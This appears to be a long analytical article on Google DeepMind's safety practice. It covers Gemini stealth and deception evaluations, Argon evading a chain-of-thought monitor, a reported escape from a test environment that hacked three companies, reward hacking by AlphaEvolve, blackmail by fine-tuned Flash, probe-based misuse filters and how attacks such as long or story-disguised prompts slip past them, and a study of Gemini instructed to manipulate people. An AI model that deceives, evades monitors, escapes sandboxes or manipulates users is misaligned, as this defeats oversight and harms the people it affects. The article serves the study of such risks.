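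In one test of situational awareness, the settings of the model's own software make its answers too short for the task, and the model has to detect this and change the settings. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support requests. It could handle more of them by breaking the rules, but a separate system makes occasional checks. To get the best score, the model must work out how the checks operate and break the rules only when it won't be caught. Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of the 11 awareness tests and 1 of the 4 stealth tests, and performed about as well overall as the 2.5 models.

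Outside testers examined the model's inclinations and found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was so poor at stealth. That argument is sound for this model, but the 2025 paper warned that it would soon stop working, and the same finding about deception will matter much more when it does.

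A model that recognised a test could also fail it on purpose and so seem less dangerous than it is. The testers looked for this in every domain and found no cases. They did find that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial setting, and in one contradictory task it wrote, "My trust in reality is fading".

The testers could see such remarks because the model's reasoning was still readable. An automated check rated 99.98 per cent of the samples comprehensible and 99.85 per cent informative about the model's answer. The company had penalised the length of the model's reasoning but, with minor exceptions, hadn't rewarded its content. It therefore saw little reason to suspect that the model had learned to write harmless-looking thoughts.

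Much of this depends on trusting the company. It ran many of the CBRN tests and all of the misalignment tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and judged the final version similar enough to rely on the results. It also didn't name most of its outside testers. A commenter on Zvi's post about the report objected that named testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer.

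### Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. At first only a group of trusted cyber defenders could use it. The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reports that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access to models before release. Earlier that year, Google had published the model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), which only summarised the framework's tests.

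Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 pages, compared with 25 for Gemini 3 Pro. The biggest change concerns misalignment, which was an exploratory item in 2025. The Argon report has a section on "loss of control", a subject that the 2025 paper had split among its other categories. The section is about thirty pages or more and covers the critical and tracked levels, the risks of automated research, and the model's alignment, including whether it cheats or oversteps its instructions.

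Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, which seems to put Argon below the acceleration level. It also found that parts of the work are becoming automated, though people are still involved. This suggests that the margin is shrinking, since parts of the work have to be automated before the whole can be.

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no critical capability level (CCL), but Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that for Argon the company "cannot rule out various thresholds". This uncertainty seems a natural result of tests designed to show when a model is still too weak to be dangerous. Under the procedure that Google DeepMind described in 2025, a model that might have reached a CCL gets the same sort of safeguards as one that has.

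Zvi found nothing in the results to suggest that Argon was extremely dangerous, and considered it fairly well aligned by everyday measures. But he notes that it recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, and that the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. He quotes a passage in which Argon decides not to sabotage a piece of software because doing so would make the model "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That was the right choice, but the reason for it would not apply if Argon concluded that it was unobserved.

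He also reports that Argon can often get round a monitor that reads its chain of thought, but does worse on hard tasks when it does. This fits ASAT's argument that a model needs its written reasoning for difficult work. His main complaints are that many of the scores were not explained and that, he thinks, Google chose between two older models for its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

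Google also planned to give trusted defenders and its own teams a version of Argon without the usual cyber restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. The FSF allows this because it treats a small, private release as less risky than a public one. This makes the company's choice of whom to trust an important safeguard.

### From one team to many

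In August 2024 ASAT wrote that its small team had led Google's strategy on severe risks. The team had a harder job than its counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic because Google builds its models into so many products. At that time, ASAT did much of the testing itself.

By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar counted many other Google teams as contributors to the work, and the Gemini 3 Pro report already shows several teams involved. ASAT supplied the stealth tests and the methods for checking the chain of thought, partner teams supplied the research behind the cyber and manipulation tests, and Google DeepMind's cybersecurity team examined the outside testers' results. ASAT still helps develop safeguards but says its role there is less central. Anca Dragan, whose organisation included ASAT in 2024, continues to represent the work in public. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan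 and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to the new model's safety and security.

Shah and Farquhar think the framework made Google notice severe risks early and start on safeguards well before it needed them. Their example is the probes that now look for misuse of Gemini, which were slow to introduce because they affect so many parts of Google's systems. This benefit is plausible, since an early warning helps most when the remedy takes a long time, but Shah and Farquhar helped write the policy. Now that the work is spread more widely, it is also harder for outsiders to know whom to ask than when one small team did most of it.

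### The lawmakers' letter

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other developers had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, weeks before it published even a short account of the model's safety. A spokesperson told *TIME* that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

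The lawmakers had complained about when Google told the public about its testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reply was mainly about whether the company had tested the model. Google's position on the timing was that a preview is not yet a full release. In the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one detailed technical report for each family of models, with the next to follow once the 2.5 series was "generally available". People had been using the preview for more than six weeks by that date.

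This distinction is hard to defend on safety grounds, since someone with bad intentions can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. Version 3.1 of Google's own framework counts every release outside the company, previews included, as an external deployment, which normally requires a risk assessment first. But the framework sets no deadline for publishing the results, so Google could comply fully and still publish them long after release. The company has since been quicker, publishing the Gemini 3 Pro report in the month of that model's release and Dragan and Popa's post on Argon about two weeks after the first outside users got access.

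### The test that reached real companies

According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2026 that Gemini models had escaped from a testing environment and hacked three companies. A contractor was running the test. The harm came from the kind of test that is supposed to show whether a model is dangerous before it can hurt anyone.

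The FSF barely covers such a case. Its rules on safeguards are mostly about releasing a model, using it inside Google and preventing the theft of its weights. A contractor's test is probably closest to what the policy calls a low-risk external deployment, meaning a small, private release, for example to a few trusted testers. Google may allow such a release before carrying out the full assessment if the appropriate governance function accepts the risk. The exception is reasonable, because somebody has to use a model to assess it. But it assumes that the risk is small when the users are few and trustworthy. That is true of misuse, where the danger comes from the user, but not of a model that can act on other computers by itself, because its reach depends on how well the testers have sealed off the practice network.

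When Google launched Argon later that month, it listed four areas in which it needed stronger safeguards. According to Hindustan Times, these were misuse, attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads, monitoring for misalignment, and "hardening the sandboxing environments", the sealed-off systems in which models run. The last two relate directly to what had gone wrong. They also apply during testing, before Google has the results it needs to decide whether to release a model.

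## Safety training and misuse filters in the Gemini models

The Frontier Safety Framework sets out when a Gemini model needs safeguards. The Gemini Safety team, which trains and tests the current Gemini models for safe behaviour, does much of the work of building them. Researchers from ASAT have helped, including some who mainly study misalignment.

### What Gemini Safety does

In a job advertisement titled *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, Google DeepMind calls its Gemini Safety team "accountable for the safety and fairness behavior" of its latest Gemini models. The team's researchers improve the training data and algorithms of the models that users talk to. They also do a lot of automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model misbehave.

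Google publishes little about this work. Shah explained in 2024 that most of it is applying existing research techniques, which rarely produces papers. Job advertisements are therefore among the better public sources, though they mostly describe what a team hopes to do.

*Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, a 2026 Google DeepMind job advertisement, says that filtering a model's output and training it to refuse requests suit single exchanges but "are not enough" for agents that plan and act over a long time. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a company's servers, and it deletes the backups. The agent had no harmful request to refuse. Google DeepMind wanted the new employee to rethink how to train such agents to be safe, and to take the methods from research into Gemini.

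The job involves close work with ASAT. Shah wrote in 2024 that there were no "sharp and fast lines" between the two teams. ASAT was then studying activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations as it runs. Gemini Safety had an intern who had published research on making safety training more robust. Most of Gemini Safety's projects, and several of ASAT's, aimed at safety practices that researchers could test immediately.

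The responsibilities still overlap. Google DeepMind's job listing *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* also describes a role "accountable for the safety and behavior" of the latest Gemini models, but that role focuses on severe misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

### What a probe reads

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop determined attackers, so Google also monitors what users ask. One way is to have a second language model check every request, but this could double the cost of running the service if that model is about as capable as the first.

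Probes require much less computation. They use the activations that Gemini already computes for each token (a word or part of a word) in a request, so the only extra computation is running the probe itself.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took the activations from a layer halfway through the model. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores:

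score = (w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n) / n

Here x_j is the list of activations for token j, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns from requests labelled harmless or harmful. If the score passes a threshold, a safeguard can intervene before Gemini gives its usual answer.

Cyberattacks are difficult for such a filter because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. The researchers' harmless examples include a request to explain how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and their harmful ones include a request for instructions on breaking into a database. A filter that blocked both would be useless to security staff and would irritate many ordinary programmers.

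### Why long requests defeat simple probes

Users can give Gemini about a million tokens at once, enough for several codebases. Kramár and colleagues inserted harmful requests into very long prompts of this kind. A probe that averaged its scores across the prompt missed 99 per cent of the requests.

Averaging token scores can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose each token in a harmful 20-token sentence scores 5, and every harmless token scores −1. The sentence alone averages 5. With 20 harmless tokens added, the average falls to 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −1, the same as for a harmless prompt. An "attention probe", which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, has a similar problem. It handled short requests well but missed 88 per cent of the long attacks.

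The researchers' MultiMax probe uses the highest scores in the text instead of the average, so harmless text can't dilute them. But every additional token is another opportunity for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by accident, independently of the others, a 1,000-token request has a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off the filter. For 900,000 tokens, the chance is

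1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59 per cent

One version of MultiMax caught every long attack and also flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

For further tests, Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design, which moves a ten-token window through the text, calculates a weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest one. A harmful sentence can fill a whole window, so it usually influences the result more than a single odd token does. The probe missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short examples.

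Training an attention probe on long examples worked about as well as using a better design, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit into the chips' memory. The selected probe still missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, perhaps partly because its training data included only 41 such attacks.

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, to test about 2,500 probe designs. It independently produced a design similar to MultiMax, and its final design performed about as well as the selected probe. When the researchers used the same system to write better attacks, it sometimes crashed the servers with extremely long prompts, because their scoring counted a missing response as a success. This was a case of reward hacking, the problem that their colleagues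 designed MONA to address.

### Accuracy and cost

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
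| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Averaging probe | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The weighted error combines nine error rates, four of which appear here. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare and the filter should almost never disturb other users. Jailbreaks are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

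In one caption, Kramár and colleagues claim that their probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes do cost far less, but in the full results the selected probe performs slightly worse than Flash and Pro. In the paper's text, they more cautiously call the performance comparable, which fits the wide error bars.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers weight the errors. At first they counted a false alarm fifty times as heavily as a missed attack. By that measure the selected probe scored 0.88 per cent, better than Pro (0.94) and Flash (1.32). They changed the weights because the filters were letting too many attacks through. A company that most wants to avoid annoying its customers would therefore prefer the probe, while one more worried about attackers might pay for Flash.

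### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

Google can combine the two by having a probe decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a language model. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million requests are attacks, and that checking a request with a language model costs a tenth of a cent.

| Probe's score | Requests | Attacks among them | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 919,500 | 50 | Gemini answers |
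| Middle | 80,000 | 470 | The language model checks them, catches 420 attacks and wrongly flags 1,500 harmless requests |
| High | 500 | 480 | The safeguard steps in |

Checking all million requests with the language model would cost $1,000. Here it checks 80,000 of them for $80, and running the probe on all million adds about 10 cents. Together they catch 900 attacks (480 + 420) and cause 1,520 false alarms (20 + 1,500).

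Suppose the language model alone would also have caught 900 attacks but caused 3,000 false alarms, half of them on requests the probe was confident about. The combination then does better at 8 per cent of the computing cost. This works only because the two filters make different mistakes. The language model would add nothing if it failed on exactly the requests the probe was uncertain about.

In the experiments, a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues say in the main text that the probe passed 8 per cent of requests to Flash, though an appendix gives about 3 per cent. The error bars overlap here too, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

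An obvious weakness of the arrangement is that an attack that gets a low score from the probe never reaches the language model. In the tests, an AI attacker disguised harmful requests as parts of a story, and the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them, about twice as many as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues admit that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defences.

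They also found that an attacker who learned from ten failed attempts did no better than one who made ten fresh attempts. At a success rate of 20 per cent per attempt, roughly what their attacker first achieved, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 89 per cent of the time. Google would therefore benefit from watching for accounts that make repeated attempts, as well as judging each request separately.

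### Who built the filters

The probes protect against misuse, but much of the research came from ASAT's interpretability group, whose main concern is misalignment. Arthur Conmy proposed the project, and Nanda and Shah advised on it. Conmy ran a subteam called Applied Interpretability, which the group set up around the time sparse autoencoders were proving disappointing. Google DeepMind's recruitment post for the subteam promised to use whatever worked best on Gemini, even if it taught people little about how the model works. Probes fit this approach because they can detect harmful requests without explaining the model's behavior.

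The researchers benefited from an earlier project, in which Conmy had worked with Gemini Safety on filters that used the model's activations to catch violations of ordinary content policies. Google runs Gemini for its users with highly optimised code, and getting access to the activations inside it caused what the recruitment post calls "gnarly infrastructure issues". Once the engineers had solved these, later projects could use the same infrastructure.

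Shah and Farquhar recall that putting the new probes into service still required changes in many parts of Google's systems. In their seven-author paper, Kramár and colleagues credit this work to a Google project called Gemini Introspection and thank fifteen people who worked on it. The safeguard depended on these engineers at least as much as on the researchers who designed the probe.

Google could reuse much of this work against misalignment. Applied Interpretability also planned to test whether probes could detect misaligned reasoning in a model's chain of thought with little compute. The 2025 paper separates misuse from misalignment because they need different remedies, but probes could be used against both.

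### Where Gemini's safety behaviour comes from

In its Deep Alignment work, ASAT tries to improve the model itself rather than filter its inputs. Two studies from this work concern supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a model to imitate example answers after it has learned from a huge amount of general text. Reinforcement learning usually follows SFT.

For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had completed only the general training. They applied Google's normal fine-tuning and then compared the results with the finished products, which had gone through every stage. The comparison covered:

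- dilemmas in which the model could make a misaligned choice, with a check on whether it realised that it was in a test
- harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful
- a programming task that it could cheat on
- 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio

The fine-tuned models behaved much like the finished ones, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that most of the safety behaviour they measured comes from general training and fine-tuning together, and that fine-tuning is a good place to intervene. The experiment doesn't separate the two stages' effects. Reinforcement learning may also matter indirectly, since the example answers can come from an earlier model trained with it. The researchers don't extend the finding to other companies' models, and warn that it may not hold for later versions of Gemini.

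Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* investigates why deleting bad examples from the training data often works poorly as a remedy for bad behaviour caused by fine-tuning. It looks at three faults in fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash: the model expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.

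The researchers trained Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, another language model, and varied which model, called the teacher, had written the answers. Flash again doubted the date and committed blackmail when trained on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it largely stopped when trained on Olmo's original example answers, which came from other models. Two other teachers gave similar results. The distress, however, decreased with the new prompts whichever model had written the answers.

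They then changed only some of the answers. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the two competing answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's eliminated the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts hardly changed it. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play, perhaps because a model inclined to role-play will also play a blackmailer.

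Deleting examples leaves the model without guidance on that subject, so its behavior there depends on how it generalizes from the remaining 9,266 answers, all of which still came from Gemini. Some of these may contain mild forms of the fault that a filter can't detect. Or, in line with the persona selection model, Flash may generalize from them to an overall assistant persona that includes Gemini's faults. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right, and they call the results preliminary.

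The practical lesson for developers is to replace bad examples with good ones. Google DeepMind adds that once a teacher model has a desirable trait, it is easier to pass that trait on to later models. Faults can spread in the same way. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts, less than 1 per cent of the data, increased blackmail in a model that otherwise learned from Olmo's examples.

### How close a long-term safety team should be to the product

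ASAT used to be reluctant to do this kind of work. In 2024 a reader of the team's research update objected, arguing that testing and fixing current models should be its "bread and butter", because a company has access to the complete system and far more computing power than academics do. Shah disagreed, and his warning of a tenfold slowdown comes from that reply.

He didn't want practical work to be the team's main activity, "at least while models are still not that capable". His estimate applied only to a team that gave up everything else. Suppose researchers spend 30 per cent of their time on current models, and that this time is worth a tenth as much to their long-term research. They still achieve 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73 per cent of the long-term research they would have done otherwise. A team might accept this considerable loss if its work on Gemini brought other benefits.

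By February 2025, Shah had set a goal for the year, in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, of having safeguards ready that used a model's activations and outperformed ordinary ones. He said an advantage in speed or cost alone would count, and the probes met that standard.

Google DeepMind's Applied Interpretability subteam argued for practical work on the grounds that hardly anyone used interpretability methods in real products, so researchers couldn't easily tell which ones helped. Trying them on Gemini would be a way to find out. The subteam also argued that even a filter for minor policy violations could be worthwhile to people who care only about catastrophic risks, because it would make more important filters easier to build later.

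In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar went further and argued that work on current models could carry over to the systems that will do AI research, and that those systems might arrive soon. This partly reversed their earlier view that current models were poor analogies for future risks. The change was to be expected from Shah's 2024 condition, since the models had become much more capable.

The recent projects partly support the move. Outsiders could hardly have done the fine-tuning studies, which required unfinished versions of Gemini and Google's own training data. The infrastructure for probes should remain useful for later models, but researchers generally have to retrain a probe for each new model, and the team warns that its main finding about fine-tuning may not last. The case for Deep Alignment depends on alignment improvements in current Gemini models carrying over to much more capable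 ones, which nobody has yet shown.

The two teams' tasks have become more alike. Gemini Safety is recruiting people to make agents "deeply safe and aligned", while Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* describes a part of ASAT that finds and fixes sources of misalignment in future Gemini models. The main difference now is probably how each team chooses its projects. Gemini Safety is responsible for the models that Google is about to release. Applied Interpretability told applicants that it would choose work for its effect on AGI safety, regardless of commercial incentives. That will be harder when a release depends on one of its filters, because a faulty filter needs immediate attention and research on debate can usually wait another month.

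## The responsibility team and its study of harmful manipulation

Alongside ASAT and Gemini Safety, Google DeepMind had a responsibility team until September 2026. Vice-president Helen King led the team, which reviewed models before launch and studied how they affect their users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the team had roughly 90 people, about two to three times as many as ASAT had in August 2024.

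### What the team did

The team reviewed launches, worked on content policies, tested models for CBRN risks, and studied how people interact with chatbots and how this affects them psychologically. According to DIGITIMES, it also looked for cybersecurity threats in new models.

The responsibility team worked on extreme risks as well as present harms such as bias and offensive content. The people who tested whether models could help with a biological weapon, one of the most extreme risks in the Frontier Safety Framework, belonged to the same team as those who studied the psychological effects of chatbots.

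Content policies set out what a model must not produce. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information among the main areas these policies cover. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team tests whether the models follow them, and in 2025 it completed more than 350 exercises in text, audio, images and video. The *Progress Report* covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how much of this work King's team did.

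### The review councils

King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from future AGI systems. The two councils worked closely together, according to Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety*, which named these leaders in March 2026. Google's *Progress Report* describes two other bodies, a forum for model launches and a council that includes members of Alphabet's board.

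| Body | Leaders or members | Task | Stated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Ibrahim and King, with other senior staff | Reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles | Advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Legg | Analyses extreme risks from AGI | Recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Google doesn't name them | Reviews models before launch | Approves releases |
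| AGI Futures Council | Senior managers and members of Alphabet's board | Considers the long-term benefits and risks of AGI | Makes recommendations |

Google DeepMind's web page doesn't list the other members of the two safety councils or any of their decisions. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) gives one example of the councils' influence. Reviews of early models that handled both text and images showed that the company needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias. Researchers then adopted some existing tests and developed new ones. The Responsibility and Safety Council also met before the first Gemini release to learn how to interpret the forthcoming test results.

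The example shows that a review could change what researchers worked on, but it doesn't show whether either council ever stopped or delayed a release. By February 2026 at the latest, the Launch Review forum had the power to approve releases. Google doesn't mention either safety council in its account of these forums, so outsiders can't tell whether that forum had to follow the councils' advice. King's two roles probably let her take her team's findings directly to senior managers, which may have mattered more than any formal power.

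### One method for present and extreme harms

Weidinger and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind tested the first Gemini models. Their approach covers "established harms", such as bias and breaches of privacy, and "emerging risks", such as AI help with biological weapons. Different research communities usually study these subjects, but the team found that the methods, computer systems and review bodies were largely the same for both. The nineteen authors came from several groups and included Sebastian Farquhar and Allan Dafoe of ASAT and three people from Google Research. They thank King for her help.

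Researchers first look for risks by trying to foresee what a new system might do and by monitoring incidents involving systems already in use. They then decide which risks matter most, write rules for the model, and test it against those rules during training and before release.

Development evaluations, the tests during training, help the developers improve the model. Assurance evaluations help senior staff decide whether to release it, and use prompts the developers haven't seen. Suppose developers have 500 prompts that tend to produce bad medical advice, and train the model until it answers all of them well. The model may have become safer, or it may have learned only how to answer those 500 prompts. Testing it on new prompts would help to show which of these happened.

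Weidinger and colleagues also wanted to evaluate more than the model's answers. A test of a chatbot's answers can count false statements, but only an experiment with people can show whether anyone believes them. Wider effects, such as those on the economy, require studies of society. Many of these effects become clear only once a technology is widely used, when it is harder to change. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is the main reason the team wanted to test at several stages, including after release.

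The case for a common method is convincing for organising the work, since the same staff can recruit testers, keep prompts secret and explain results to a council. It is less convincing for the measurements themselves, because tests for weapons risks have to be indirect. Manipulation suits the method well because it could cause severe harm and researchers can study it directly in people.

### Who studied manipulation

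*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested how far Gemini 3 Pro could change people's beliefs and behaviour. Google had already summarised some of the results in the model's November 2025 safety report.

Shah and Farquhar credit the study to an unnamed "partner team" of ASAT. The study lists Google DeepMind as an affiliation but no team. It probably came from the responsibility team, whose research covered how people interact with chatbots. Two of the study's twelve authors, Laura Weidinger and Will Hawkins, had also worked on the 2024 paper about testing. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't establish which team each author belonged to.

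### How manipulation differs from persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that bypasses people's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion, by contrast, gives people facts and reasons they can examine.

One of the study's invented products is a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes for 90 per cent of users but leaves 30 per cent groggy the next morning. A chatbot that recommends the tablet and gives both figures is using rational persuasion. If it says that the customer will lose their job unless they sleep better, and that only three packets are left, it is using fear and false urgency. The customer might buy the tablets in either case, and might be glad they did.

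The researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. They consider manipulation harmful in itself because it doesn't respect a person's ability to decide. It causes further harm if it works and leaves the person worse off. They therefore measured how often Gemini used manipulative tactics separately from how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

The researchers looked for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt the information around them, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They chose these from a 2024 paper on persuasive AI by Seliem El-Sayed, Canfer Akbulut and others, after consulting outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

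### The experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. In each country, one experiment dealt with public policy, one with investment and one with health. The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of roughly equal size.

- **Cards:** Participants read cards with arguments that favoured one side.
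- **AI told to persuade:** Participants talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent information.
- **AI told to manipulate:** Gemini had the same sort of hidden goal, and its instructions also told it to use particular manipulative tactics.

A participant in the American investment experiment began by dividing an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. Suppose she put 60 per cent into the risky fund. If Gemini then argued for the risky fund, the researchers recorded a stronger belief only if she raised that share to at least 80 per cent, halfway from 60 to 100. If Gemini argued for the steady fund, they recorded a change of sides if she moved most of the money there.

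She could then ask to discuss her choice with a financial adviser, and she could stake a one-dollar bonus on it instead of keeping the money. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In the health experiments, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply of a food supplement.

The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious. An ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the study. Participants had to pass a quiz on the debriefing at the end.

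### How much people changed

The following percentages are based on the researchers' counts for all three countries together. The odds ratio is for the AI told to manipulate, relative to the cards, with its 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | AI told to persuade | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Stronger belief | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
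| Policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy | Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Investment | Stronger belief | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Investment | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Investment | Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Investment | Staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
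| Health | Stronger belief | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health | Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health | Took trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

An odds ratio can make an effect look larger than it is. In the investment experiments, 99 people in the card group strengthened their belief and 489 did not, so the odds were 99/489, or about 0.20. With the manipulative AI, the odds were 316/328, or about 0.96. The odds ratio is therefore 4.76, but the share of people who strengthened their belief was 17% in the card group and 49% with the manipulative AI, slightly less than three times as high.

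Gemini was most effective on investment and had a smaller effect on policy. On health, Gemini, when told to persuade, strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Changing people's beliefs was easier than getting them to act. The groups differed by a statistically significant amount on only two of the six actions, signing a petition and staking a bonus.

In the policy experiments, the AI that was told to persuade argued for one side throughout. Many participants evidently didn't notice, as they gave it an average of 3.7 out of 5 for offering a balanced and objective view.

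### Whether the tactics worked

The researchers used another language model to check Gemini's conversations about policy for the eight tactics. The model detected at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's responses when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was told only to persuade. Every conversation had at least five exchanges. If the tactics occurred independently in each response, about 37 per cent of five-response conversations in which Gemini was told only to persuade would have contained at least one (1 − 0.912^5). The true figure is probably lower, since the tactics are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

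Despite this large difference in tactics, the results were nearly the same. In the policy experiments, 49 per cent of the relevant participants changed sides after talking to the AI told to manipulate, compared with 46 per cent for the AI told to persuade, and the difference wasn't significant. Most of the AI's advantage over the cards therefore seems to have come from something other than manipulative tactics. For the investment experiments, Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may help people engage with the details. They also cite Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that AI systems persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of facts.

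Manipulation seemed to matter more in other cases. Compared with the AI told to persuade, the AI told to manipulate strengthened more beliefs about investment and made more people change sides on health.

Some tactics may have been counterproductive. People changed less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where Gemini maligned other groups or cast doubt on outside information. But these are only correlations. Gemini might have used appeals to fear mainly when someone was already resisting its arguments, in which case the resistance would explain the smaller change. The researchers didn't correct this analysis for the number of comparisons, and they had to revise the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

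### Problems in interpreting the results

The cards make it hard to compare topics. In the health experiments they looked like customer reviews, and they were much more persuasive than the cards about investment. The AI told to manipulate strengthened a larger share of beliefs about health (59 per cent) than about investment (49 per cent), but the odds ratio for health is close to 1 because the cards did almost as well. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference. They also suspect that safety training made Gemini a duller conversation partner on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

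None of the groups talked to a neutral AI or to one that openly admitted its goal, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of manipulation from that of a conversation with a well-informed chatbot. The simulated conversations, in which a language model played the participant, did include a version of Gemini whose only task was to help the participant decide. It used one of the tactics in 1.9 per cent of its responses, so Gemini seems to manipulate people rarely unless somebody gives it a reason to.

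Manipulation is also hard to recognise. The language model that checked the conversations was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but its judgements matched those of human raters in only 57 per cent of a set of harder cases. Experts agreed with the model only slightly more than chance would predict, and they agreed with ordinary raters even less. The AI told to manipulate almost certainly used more of these tactics, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

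The results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the United States or the United Kingdom, 22 showed a significant difference. Participants in India were more willing to act on policy and health, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

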